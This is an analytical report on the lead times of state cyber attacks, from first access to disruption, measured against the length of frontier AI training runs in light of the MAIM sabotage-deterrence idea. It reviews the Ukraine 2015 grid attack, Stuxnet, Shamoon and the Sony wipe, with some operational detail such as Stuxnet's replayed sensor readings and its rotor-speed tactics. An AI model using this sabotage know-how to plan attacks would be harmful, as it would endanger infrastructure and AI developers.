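# How long state cyber attacks take to prepare, from first access to disruption

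## What a lead time measures, and how long a training run lasts

A state cyber attack is an operation in which a government, or a group working for one, breaks into somebody else's computers. Most such operations steal information. A much smaller number are disruptive, meaning that they cut electricity, damage machinery or erase data that an organisation needs to function. The victim of a disruptive attack usually notices within minutes. By then the attackers have often been at work for weeks, months or years, and hardly anybody outside their own service has seen their work.

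Artificial intelligence has made the length of that hidden work a practical question. The most capable AI models are produced by frontier training runs, which occupy very large clusters of chips for weeks or months. Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's runs, and under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would deter each other's AI projects by threatening such sabotage. A run may last only about three months. If a precise attack takes a year to prepare, a state that starts preparing when the run starts will miss it, and only states that broke in beforehand can make the threat credibly. The question is therefore whether any state has ever mounted a precise disruption in less time than a frontier training run takes.

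Published figures alone don't settle how long an attack takes to prepare, because people count from different events. An attack on 23 December 2015 cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Three specialists from the SANS Institute analysed it with E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information. Their report, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), puts the attackers' entry "more than six months" before the outage, and a chart in it starts the attack in March 2015. The two are compatible, but a writer will report a lead time of six months or about nine, depending on whether they copy the sentence or the chart.

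### How an operation unfolds

The usual description of such an attack is the industrial control system kill chain, which Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published in 2015. An industrial control system is the set of computers that monitor and operate physical equipment such as circuit breakers or centrifuges. Assante and Lee added a second stage, for the physical process, to an older list of steps that analysts at the arms company Lockheed Martin had drawn up for ordinary computer intrusions. They then applied the kill chain to Ukraine in the E-ISAC analysis, which they co-wrote.

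Stage 1 begins with attackers choosing and studying a target from outside its network. Nobody reported seeing this in Ukraine, but E-ISAC infers it from how well the attackers coordinated the later steps. The attackers then gained a foothold in the companies' business networks when office staff opened malicious documents sent by email. This kind of entry takes moments once someone opens the file, though attackers may wait a long time for that to happen.

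The attackers spread from the foothold, mainly by collecting passwords and logging in as if they were employees. They also look for connections from the business network to the network where the control system sits, and they copy out whatever they need to plan the rest. Much of this is slow because it has to look normal. Once the attackers have broken into the control system, Stage 1 is complete, but nothing has stopped working, and Assante and Lee still do not call it an attack on that system.

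An attacker with modest aims could finish here, because a wiper, malware that destroys data so that the computers holding it stop working, requires little knowledge of what those computers are for. Opening chosen circuit breakers requires much more knowledge, which attackers acquire in Stage 2. The three Ukrainian companies used three different systems to manage their distribution grids, so the attackers had to learn to operate each one. They also had to write malicious software for equipment in the substations. E-ISAC judges with high confidence that the attackers tested their capabilities beforehand, probably on similar equipment of their own, because success by luck would not fit the professionalism of the rest of the attack.

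The last steps of the chain, delivery, installation and execution, go quickly. The attackers had been inside the three companies for more than half a year, and their attacks on all three began within 30 minutes of one another. E-ISAC thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and their ability to synchronise an attack on several sites, rather than their tools.

The chain has no step for waiting, which matters when measuring how long an attack takes. Attackers who have finished testing can wait until a minister gives an order or a war begins. They still have to keep their access when passwords change and machines are replaced, but they are no longer preparing the attack.

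### Four durations for one operation

A lead time ends with the disruptive effect, the moment the victim's service, data or equipment stops working as intended. That moment is easy to identify, but four different starting points are in common use.

Access lead time runs from initial access, the attackers' first working entry into any part of the victim's network. Campaign lead time runs from the start of work on the operation and includes earlier operations it builds on. Control lead time runs from entry into the system that the attackers manipulate. Order-to-effect time runs from the decision to strike and applies when the attackers already have access and tools in place.

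In an invented example, a state's hackers begin an operation against a water company on 1 March 2030 by breaking into an engineering firm and stealing the plans of the water company's pumping stations. On 10 January 2031 an employee of the water company opens a malicious attachment. On 20 June the hackers enter the system that runs the pumps, and by 5 September they have built and tested a way to stop the pumps. They then wait until 14 November, when their government gives the order. The pumps stop on 17 November.

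| Measure | Clock starts at | Days until the pumps stop |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign lead time | Theft of the plans, 1 March 2030 | 626 |
| Access lead time | Opening of the attachment, 10 January 2031 | 311 |
| Control lead time | Entry into the pump control system, 20 June 2031 | 150 |
| Order-to-effect time | Government's order, 14 November 2031 | 3 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that this attack took three days, five months, ten months, or more than a year and a half. The longest of these is about two hundred times the shortest.

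Access lead time is the best of the four for comparing cases, because investigators nearly always try to date the first entry, while outsiders seldom see records of orders and early planning. But it does not fully answer the question about training runs. A state that starts from nothing also needs the time before entry, so its requirement lies between the access and campaign figures. A state with pre-positioned access (access gained and kept before any decision to use it) may need only the order-to-effect time. In the invented case, a state starting from nothing would miss the run by many months, while one with pre-positioned access could stop it within the week.

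### When a disruption counts as precise

A fast attack is of little use if it misses. A disruption is precise if it hits the chosen target at the chosen time, achieves the intended effect and does little damage elsewhere. An operation must meet all four criteria, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

It is usually easiest to judge whether the attackers hit their chosen target, since a wrong victim tends to be conspicuous. Timing is harder to judge, because attackers may have chosen the date of an outage or may just have finished their preparations that day. Near-simultaneous effects at separate sites, as in Ukraine, are decent evidence that somebody chose the hour, but not that they chose it long in advance. A saboteur aiming at a training run would need to be able to set the time long in advance, because the run ends on the developer's schedule.

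The intended effect is the hardest to establish, because outsiders have to infer it from the result. The Ukrainian attackers also flooded a power company's call centre with calls. E-ISAC reports that this first looked like an attempt to stop customers from telling the operators how far the outage extended, but after reviewing all the evidence, its analysts thought it more likely that the attackers wanted to frustrate the customers. Claims that an operation "achieved its aim" therefore deserve suspicion unless there is a leaked plan, an indictment or a design so specific that it can be interpreted in only one way. The size of an effect also depends on who measures it. E-ISAC rates the Ukrainian outages as low in their impact on the national power system, but supposes that the companies themselves would rate them high or critical.

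Damage outside the target can be measured by counting the victims whom the attackers had no reason to hit. Such victims are hard to avoid with malware that spreads by itself. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity of effect and control trade off against one another, which he calls the "subversive trilemma". He therefore has a general reason to expect hurried operations to cause unintended damage.

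Where evidence on a test is missing, the fair verdict is "unproven". This will happen fairly often, and it matters most for fast operations, because one fast attack shown to be precise would be enough to answer the question yes.

### What the record leaves out

The dates in published accounts err in both directions.

Investigators date the first entry from the earliest trace they can find, but there may have been earlier ones. Intruders have good reason to remove the evidence. E-ISAC thinks the attackers in Ukraine probably moved quickly away from their initial footholds to blend in as authorised users, and at the end they deleted some of the logs. If the water company's surviving records began only on 1 April 2031, its investigators would publish an access lead time of 230 days, which would be 81 days too short. An access lead time is therefore a minimum unless there is good reason to think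 the investigators found the true first entry.

Work on the attackers' own premises leaves even less evidence. E-ISAC notes that the development step mostly takes place on the adversary's networks, which limits the forensic evidence, and its own account of testing in Ukraine is an inference. Control lead time can also understate the preparation, because a team that spent a year practising on purchased equipment may need only a few weeks inside the real system, and the victim can see only those weeks.

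Waiting, by contrast, makes the access lead time longer than the preparation. The hackers in the invented case were ready on 5 September, then waited 70 days for the order. Their access lead time was 311 days, but they needed only 238 of those to get ready. Real victims can rarely find out when the attackers became ready, so a long access lead time may reflect politics more than difficulty. The emails that gave attackers access to the Ukrainian power companies were part of a broader campaign against many Ukrainian organisations. Attackers who gather access that widely may not have chosen a victim yet, so it would be odd to count all the time until the effect as preparation.

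Some operations are missing from the record altogether because they failed or were discovered before they did anything. Others may be missing because they worked so well that the victim blamed a faulty part, or told nobody. These gaps could bias the recorded lead times in either direction. Defenders have more time to notice a long operation, so the recorded operations may be quicker than the average attempt. But attackers who hurry make more mistakes, which could instead make the recorded operations slower than average. The successes that drew the least notice, which would probably score best on precision, could have taken any length of time.

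Because of these gaps, a single well-documented case can show that a state managed a precise disruption in, say, 80 days, but even many slow cases can't show that 80 days is impossible, especially when some of the slow attackers may have been waiting for permission.

### How long a frontier training run lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has the best collection of training run lengths. Its table covers notable models from 2010 to July 2025. Six of them took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, which puts them at or near the frontier of their day.

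| Model | Developer | Published | Operations in training | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta AI | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
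| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |

The figures are close together. Grok 3 took about seventeen times as much computation as GPT-4 but finished in five fewer days, so its developer must have used more and better chips. Some of the figures are uncertain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips, citing leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch's 95 days is the midpoint of that range, so the two figures may well come from the same source.

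Some training runs have lasted longer. Falcon-180B, a large language model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days to train in 2023, though it used far less computation than GPT-4. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game, had the longest run in Epoch's table, at 296 days. Neither is a good guide to how a leading developer with plenty of chips trains models now.

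In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, each among the five largest by computation when it came out, Epoch AI nonetheless finds that training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Most of that growth seems to have come early. GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95, but the six models above show no rise over nearly two years. If training time had grown by 1.4 times a year after GPT-4, a model released at the same time as Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days.

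Economics may also limit how long a training run lasts. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting earlier gives more days of computing, but with worse chips and algorithms. If L is the length of the run in years and g the combined yearly rate of improvement, the useful computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain from hardware. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length about 0.71 years, which matches Epoch's published 8.6 months (roughly 260 days). Epoch's confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its median date for frontier runs to reach the limit is May 2027.

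A post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, tests this model against past runs and finds two of its assumptions false. Past run lengths fall within all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but the data do not support its account of how researchers choose a length. A defender of the model, replying under the post, concedes that developers mostly weigh the gains they see during training against the downside of releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays this fast. That limit seems plausible as a maximum, but it is not a forecast of what developers will do.

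A bigger weakness of all these figures is that they give one number per model, while training now has more than one phase. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and rewards the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, describes roughly this sequence and notes that new methods can blur the line. It says that a model's hard-to-predict abilities are created in pre-training and that later work draws them out. On that view, a saboteur who arrives after pre-training is too late to disrupt the most important phase, but may still be able to do a lot of damage to the later ones.

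Reinforcement learning also has no fixed end. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of its model GPT-6 Astra, and restarted one of them on 28 August 2026. A developer can therefore keep working on a model after finishing its first version, and can pause and resume a run. Start dates can also change. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that the company postponed its next pre-training from November to January. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A saboteur would presumably consider a delay of that length worth causing.

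Searches turned up no published training time for any 2026 frontier model, for either pre-training or reinforcement learning. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 100,000 processors for GPT-6 Astra, but the length of the run can't be calculated from that without the total amount of computation. The most recent published length for a frontier model is still Grok 3's, from February 2025.

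On this evidence, 90 days and 260 days are reasonable lengths for a short and a long reference run. The short run matches Grok 3 and is at the low end of the six frontier models, so it is the stricter test for an attacker. The long run is Epoch's economic ceiling, and it also covers pre-training of ordinary length followed by about five months of reinforcement learning. The five months is a guess, which is necessary because developers don't disclose the real figure. A state that can prepare an operation from scratch in under 90 days could do so within practically any frontier run of known length. If preparation takes more than 260 days, the attack would come too late even for the long run, unless the attackers were already inside when the run began.

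## Olympic Games against Iran's centrifuges, 2005–2010

Olympic Games was the American code name for a joint American and Israeli campaign to sabotage the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It is best known for its malware, which security researchers named Stuxnet. Advocates of MAIM use the campaign as a model, so its actual timetable matters. David Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, gives an inside account of the decisions, based on 18 months of interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials. The other main evidence comes from analysts who took the malware apart. Their findings match his account well on how the operation worked, but rather poorly on when things happened.

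### Why slow damage needed detailed knowledge

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Ralph Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Broken centrifuges were common at the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke, connecting them in groups of 164 called cascades, and fitting valves that cut off any machine that began to vibrate while the rest kept spinning.

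The saboteurs wanted to make the damage look like those ordinary failures so that it could continue for years. One of the architects told Sanger that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Wrecking the whole plant at once might have been simpler, but Iran would have looked for the cause, and it could manufacture replacements.

The attack left little room for error. The oldest known version of Stuxnet closed valves on most of the centrifuges in a cascade to raise the gas pressure to about five times normal and strain the rotors. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, a rise of that size would bring the gas close to the point where it turns solid inside the spinning rotor. Too small a rise would achieve nothing, while too large a rise could destroy so many centrifuges at once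 that nobody would blame bad parts. Finding the right level requires good knowledge of how the plant runs.

The attackers plainly had that knowledge. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that this "valve version" checked the labels on valves and sensors against the layout of Natanz. The malware waited about 30 days for enrichment to reach a steady state, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, and replayed them during the attack so that the operators saw nothing wrong.

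Later versions changed the speed of the rotors instead. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, note that the top speed in the code is almost exactly the maximum the aluminium rotor can withstand. The code also checked for two particular makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz regularly but did not know which makes Iran used there, so if Natanz was the target, the attackers had information about its equipment that the inspectors lacked.

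### The dates, and where they conflict

The malware's dates come mainly from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011) and the later study by McDonald and colleagues. Several are compile times, which show when programmers turned source code into a finished program.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers a control server for the valve version | McDonald and colleagues |
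| 2006 | American officials propose the operation to President Bush | Sanger |
| 15 November 2007 | Someone submits the valve version to a public malware scanner | McDonald and colleagues |
| 2008 | Centrifuges spin out of control in the first small attacks | Sanger |
| 22 June 2009 | The attackers compile the oldest known speed version | Symantec |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | At least 11 cascades stop working, and Iran replaces about 1,000 centrifuges around this time | Albright and colleagues |
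| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | The attackers compile two more speed versions | Symantec |
| 17 June 2010 | The security firm VirusBlokAda reports the malware | Symantec |

The 2005 date is the least certain. McDonald and colleagues infer that the Stuxnet project had already begun when a server disguised as an advertising agency's site was registered, but the registration shows only that somebody was building infrastructure. Langner speculates that Iran designed the pressure controls at Natanz between 2003 and 2006, so the attackers may not have had a finished design to study in 2005. The valve version also shares a code base with Flame, a spying tool that American officials told Sanger was not part of Olympic Games, so the servers could have been set up for another espionage project.

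Centrifuges may well have failed in 2008, but nothing in the recovered code confirms that a speed attack was responsible. Sanger describes tests in which the worm made centrifuges speed up or slow down until they broke. He writes that officials declared it ready for Natanz only after the decisive demonstration, which he places towards the end of Bush's term. Yet the version circulating in November 2007 closed valves and did not change speeds, and the oldest surviving speed version dates from June 2009, five months after Bush left office. McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed which nobody has recovered, and one of those may have attacked speeds in 2008. Officials may also have confused two versions when they recalled events years later.

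### Years of spying and testing

The attackers first needed a map of the plant's controls. Sanger reports that they planted a small program, which they called a beacon, to record how the controllers connected to the centrifuges and send the results to the National Security Agency. This took months. The agency and Unit 8200, its Israeli counterpart, began work on the worm only after that.

The worm then had to be tested on real centrifuges. Libya had bought the same type as Iran from the same Pakistani smuggling network, and had handed them over when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. American officials borrowed some from a weapons laboratory in Tennessee and began building replicas. They spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not realise what the tests were for. In these trials the worm lay hidden for days or weeks before it acted,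 and the attack worked only after several false starts.

This work probably could not have gone much faster. A programmer can correct a mistake in minutes, but testing whether the corrected code breaks a rotor means running real machines through the whole cycle again. The tests also have to confirm that the control room looks normal throughout. Before Sanger published his account, Symantec had concluded from the code alone that the attackers would have needed a mirrored set-up with the same controllers and attached equipment.

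In a scenario it labels as speculation, Symantec estimated that the full cycle might have taken six months and five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers. It made the estimate before anyone had recognised the valve version as Stuxnet.

The valve version of Stuxnet existed by November 2007. If work began when the attackers registered the server in November 2005, they built that version in about two years at most. Writers often say Stuxnet took five years to develop, but that figure describes the length of the campaign better than the time it took to make the weapon. The closest match among the published dates is the four years and seven months from the server registration to the discovery in June 2010, and more than half of that span came after the attackers had a complete weapon.

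### Two ways across the air gap

The control systems at Natanz were separated from the internet by an air gap, so somebody had to carry the code in. Sanger's sources describe a mix of spies and unwitting accomplices among the engineers and maintenance workers with access to the plant, and say that thumb drives were critical for the early versions.

On 8 January 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published findings about a Dutch agent's part in the operation (Erasmus University Rotterdam, *The Stuxnet Operation*). As Aksunger (2024) summarises them in *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer named Erik van Sabben in 2005, and he installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. He already did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there, according to NL Times. The code probably travelled in a water pump, and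 it is unclear whether he knew it was there.

Parts of this story remain unsettled. *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*, another summary of the same investigation, dates Van Sabben's role to 2008. OODA Loop notes that earlier reports said Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer for a similar purpose. In IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet*, the legal researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says that the early version required physical access and that Van Sabben "possibly" provided it.

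If the Volkskrant dates are right, the courier was available about two years before the delivery. That need not have delayed the operation, because the mapping and programming could go on in the meantime. But Dutch intelligence would then have recruited him before American officials proposed the operation, by Sanger's dating. A state without such a person would have had to find an engineer with a plausible reason to visit a guarded nuclear site, which is hard to do at short notice.

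The 2009 version relied less on any one courier because it had more ways of spreading by itself and the attackers released it into organisations outside the plant. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*, the attackers may have lacked direct access to Natanz by then and hoped the worm would travel there from related facilities. They did not need to send an agent into the plant, but they no longer controlled when the worm arrived. Albright and colleagues think the worm could have taken months to reach Natanz.

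### Twelve hours to infect, months to do damage

One set of figures makes Stuxnet look astonishingly quick. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had infected and when, so Symantec could compare the compile times with the first infections. The June 2009 version reached its first victim 12 hours after the attackers compiled it. Across all ten initial infections the gap ran from 12 hours to 28 days, with an average of 19 days. (Symantec gives the median as 26 days, though the ten gaps it lists have a median nearer 24.)

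These gaps cover only the first stage of delivery, from the program's completion, after all the spying and testing, to its arrival on a computer in one of the five outside organisations. The worm still had to reach Natanz and find the right controllers. It then normally monitored the motors for about 13 days before it first raised their speed, and for about another 27 days before it slowed them down. The shortest control lead time was therefore about two weeks for the speed versions and about a month for the valve version, however quickly the attackers delivered them.

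The time from release to damage is much longer. The June 2009 version infected its first computer on 23 June. IAEA data show that a major problem struck one of the plant's centrifuge halls sometime between mid-November and late January. If that version caused it, the damage came roughly 146 to 222 days after release, too slow to disrupt a 90-day training run but fast enough to disrupt a 260-day one. There was a smaller drop by August, within ten weeks of the release, when Iran was feeding uranium to ten of the hall's cascades instead of 12, but the centrifuges could have stopped for many other reasons.

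Even the faster of these figures is for an update to an existing operation. By June 2009 the attackers already had a map of the plant, replica centrifuges and at least one earlier version of the malware. The campaign lead time, from the 2006 proposal to the large losses, was about three to four years. The access lead time was about two to three years if Van Sabben's reported visit in 2007 was the first entry, and longer if the beacons got in before him. Earlier attacks may have done some damage. If the failures that Sanger dates to 2008 were the first effect, the campaign lead time falls to between one and three years.

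Sanger also reports a far shorter interval. In the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public, President Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and "within a week" a new version disabled just under 1,000 centrifuges. This timing is difficult to accept because the known speed versions normally needed 13 days of observation before acting, and the newest dates from April. The IAEA data also put the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges roughly half a year earlier. An unrecovered version already inside the plant could have acted within a week, but it seems more likely that the officials misremembered the date. In any case, Obama was only allowing an existing operation to continue.

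### Centrifuges lost and time gained

The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges is inferred from inspection reports. Iran had at most 8,692 installed, according to Albright and colleagues, and officials close to the IAEA told them that up to ten per cent could fail in a year. At that rate, about 220 would fail in three months through ordinary breakage, so something unusual probably happened. A batch of badly made parts could also explain the failures, although the machines had run well for some time beforehand. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of frequency converter that the malware looked for, and Langner says no information is available on how many controllers it infected.

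Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his people had caught the virus before it did any harm. He dated its arrival to "one year and several months" before November 2010, which fits the June 2009 release.

The effect on Iran's stockpile is even harder to identify. Production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed far below what the machines should have achieved. Sanger reports Obama administration estimates of a setback of 18 months to two years, which some experts inside and outside the government doubted. The National Interest's *These Olympic Games Launched a New Era of Cyber Sabotage* puts the setback at six to twelve months. All of these estimates depend on a guess about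 how well Iran would have done without the attack.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) argues that turning access into a working weapon is so complex that cyber attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people assumed. He concludes that cyber weapons give strong states a marginal extra advantage over weak ones, and that considerable social and technical uncertainties limit even that. Many people had drawn the opposite lesson from Stuxnet, that cyber weapons would let weak states hurt strong ones. The reported cost of the attack supports Lindsay's view. Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* calls it a billion-dollar attack, and if that is even roughly right, the attackers paid about a million dollars for each centrifuge.

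Langner argues that the tactics are generic, that others will copy them, and that an attack of this kind does not require the resources of a nation state. He is probably right that a second attacker could skip much of the invention. But a map of Natanz and a stock of Libyan centrifuges would not help against a different plant, so they would still have to do the reconnaissance and testing that took much of the time here.

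Lindsay now treats Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School's announcement of a talk by him. If he is right, there may be no clear date from which to measure Stuxnet's campaign lead time.

### How precise it was

Olympic Games clearly passes only one of the four tests of precision, hitting the chosen target. The checks in the code match Natanz so closely that it is hard to imagine another intended target.

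The operation was much weaker on timing, because the attackers chose the conditions for an attack but not its date. The valve version acted only after the cascades had run steadily for long enough, and McDonald and colleagues note that its control servers did not give the attackers fine-grained control over it. This suited a campaign with no deadline, but it would be a serious handicap against a target that exists for only three months.

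No one has proved whether the operation achieved its intended effect. McDonald and colleagues think the switch from valves to rotor speeds suggests that the valve version had not fully met the attackers' goals. Langner instead attributes the switch to the attackers becoming, by 2009, more interested in trying out a new kind of weapon and less concerned about being caught. Both explanations are guesses about motive based on changes in the code. There may never be a better answer, because the damage was designed to look like ordinary wear, which makes it almost impossible for outsiders to count.

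The evidence of damage elsewhere differs by version. The valve version spread only through project files for Siemens controllers. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that it spread so quietly that nobody would have discovered it without its more conspicuous successor. The speed versions spread much more widely. By the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. Very few of those computers can have run anything that the malware would sabotage, so most of their owners only had to remove it.

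Officials told Sanger that a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer. But the infections that Symantec traced began at the five outside organisations and spread from there to their business partners, which points to a different cause. That makes the worldwide spread a predictable result of the route the attackers had chosen. They extended the worm's reach but lost control over where it went, a trade-off that Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* describes. They also lost their secrecy, because security companies could analyse the worm once it was on thousands of ordinary computers.

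## Shamoon and other early data-wiping attacks, 2012–2014

Olympic Games took years largely because the saboteurs had to learn how one plant worked and rehearse on copies of its machines. Attackers who only want to stop an organisation from functioning can skip most of that, though they still have to do the Stage 1 work of breaking in and spreading through the network. Large organisations mostly run their offices on the same few operating systems, so a wiper that destroys one office computer will usually destroy the next, and the attackers can test it on any machine they own. The time saved is easier to measure in some cases than in others, and the most famous case is the hardest to put dates on.

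### Shamoon at Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012 a wiper called Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It erased the data on hard drives and replaced it with an image, according to *Shamoon (2012)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO cyber defence centre in Estonia. Dark Reading's *30,000 Machines Infected In Targeted Attack On Saudi Aramco* quotes a company statement that the virus affected about 30,000 workstations. That was 75 per cent of the company's total, according to Dark Reading's *Saudi Aramco Restores Network After Shamoon Malware Attack*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* gives a higher figure of about 35,000. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. American intelligence officials blamed Iran, but CCDCOE notes that they offered no specific evidence, so it isn't certain that a state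 did it.

The date of entry is much less certain than the date of the wipe. In Dark Reading's *Inside The Aftermath Of The Saudi Aramco Breach*, Chris Kubecka, a security specialist who worked on the recovery, said that an employee had clicked a link in a spear-phishing email (one written to deceive a particular recipient), but that investigators still did not know when the hackers had sent it. CCDCOE says instead that a company insider with privileged access released the virus.

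Both accounts could be true, but they suggest very different lead times. An insider who already had the right passwords might have needed only days, while outsiders starting from one employee's computer would probably have needed weeks or longer to reach 30,000 machines. Without the date of the email, any estimate of the access lead time for Shamoon is a guess.

Attackers used the wiper again on Saudi organisations in 2016 and 2017. IBM's incident responders wrote that until then it had been unclear how the attackers got into the networks, and concluded that they relied heavily on Office documents sent by email. This makes Kubecka's account of the 2012 entry somewhat more plausible, but does not help to date that entry.

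Kubecka said Aramco had invested heavily in protecting its industrial control systems, but the attackers crippled the company through its desktops, mail servers and other Windows machines. To contain the attack, Aramco cut off network access for all the infected computers and remote access to its networks, which widened the disruption. The restrictions lasted until it finished cleaning up about ten days after the attack. Kubecka attributed the quick recovery to the company's size and wealth. She told Arabian Business that Aramco had used its own aircraft to fly employees to factories in Southeast Asia, presumably to buy replacement hardware, and that the attack could have crippled a smaller company.

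Shamoon clearly hit its chosen target. The Qatari gas company RasGas went offline less than two weeks later, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes that as a separate attack by suspected state-sponsored hackers, so it is not good evidence that Shamoon's damage spread. The timing also looks deliberate, because the wipe came during Ramadan, when Kubecka said half of the IT and security staff take time off. Ramadan lasts a month, though, so the attackers could have struck on whichever day they were ready.

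It is unproven whether Shamoon achieved its intended effect, which depends on what the attackers wanted. Abdullah al-Saadan, who led Saudi Aramco's inquiry, said they had targeted "the whole economy of the country", according to Al Arabiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). If so, destroying data on office computers fell far short of that aim. The Cutting Sword of Justice said it was retaliating for crimes by the Saudi regime, and a conspicuous act of destruction would have served that purpose well enough.

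### Sony Pictures, 83 days from first search to wipe

In 2014 destructive attacks reached American companies, including the casino operator Las Vegas Sands and the film studio Sony Pictures. Sony was due to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong-un, on 25 December. North Korea's official news agency had spent the summer demanding that the United States ban the film.

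The timing of the Sony attack is known unusually precisely because the FBI obtained about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) sets out the FBI's case against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who allegedly worked for a North Korean government front company. It is an FBI agent's sworn statement in support of an arrest warrant, so it had to show only probable cause, and North Korea denied responsibility. But the dates come largely from server logs and account records, which are better evidence than the memories of anonymous officials.

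| Date in 2014 | Event | Days before the wipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | The hackers research Sony and the film online, and send a malicious link to someone involved in the production | 83 |
| 22 September | They scan one of Sony's web servers | 63 |
| 25 September | A Sony employee receives the email that appears to have let them in | 60 |
| 26 September | A Sony computer first contacts an address that the malware used | 59 |
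| 21 November | Senior Sony staff receive a demand for money | 3 |
| 24 November | A threatening message appears on Sony's computers and the wiper disables thousands of them | 0 |

The access lead time was therefore about 60 days. Even counting from the first known work on the target, the operation took 83 days, slightly less than the length of a 90-day training run.

However, the hackers built on earlier work. Investigators found nine scripts for attacking Sony's Unix and Linux machines, four of which seemed to derive from existing malware. One of the accounts the hackers used for reconnaissance had also looked up an exploit database in January 2014, though nothing ties that search to Sony. The 83 days are how long a practised team needed once it had chosen a victim, and a state without such a team would need additional time to build one.

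The hackers' phishing emails were simple. On 6 September Facebook sent one of the hackers' accounts a genuine security alert, and about six hours later they had turned it into a fake one addressed to an actor in the film. The email that seems to have fooled the Sony employee offered a link to advertising videos.

The hackers put much more effort into the two months that followed. They stole unreleased films and financial records, and wrote the names of about 10,000 individual Sony computers into the malware. Shields infers from such customisation that they had probably studied the network in secret for a sustained period. They must have spent some of the 60 days on theft, so a team that only wanted to destroy data might have been quicker. Sony then added to the disruption, as Aramco had, by disconnecting between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to stop the attack from spreading.

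The Sony attack meets the tests of precision better than Olympic Games or Shamoon. Its target is certain, and because the wiper was built around a list of Sony's machines, it is unlikely to have done much harm to anyone else. The hackers also seem to have chosen the day. They demanded money three days before the attack, and the message on the screens during the attack set a deadline of 11 p.m. that evening. But the film was still a month from release, so a week's delay would hardly have mattered to them.

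The intended effect is again hard to establish. The US Department of Justice describes the attack as retaliation for the film, and it succeeded as retaliation. If the hackers wanted to suppress the film, they only partly succeeded, because Sony released it online on 24 December and in the few cinemas willing to show it. Much of the cinemas' reluctance probably came from a message of 16 December, which did not depend on the wiper and told people to stay away and to remember 11 September 2001.

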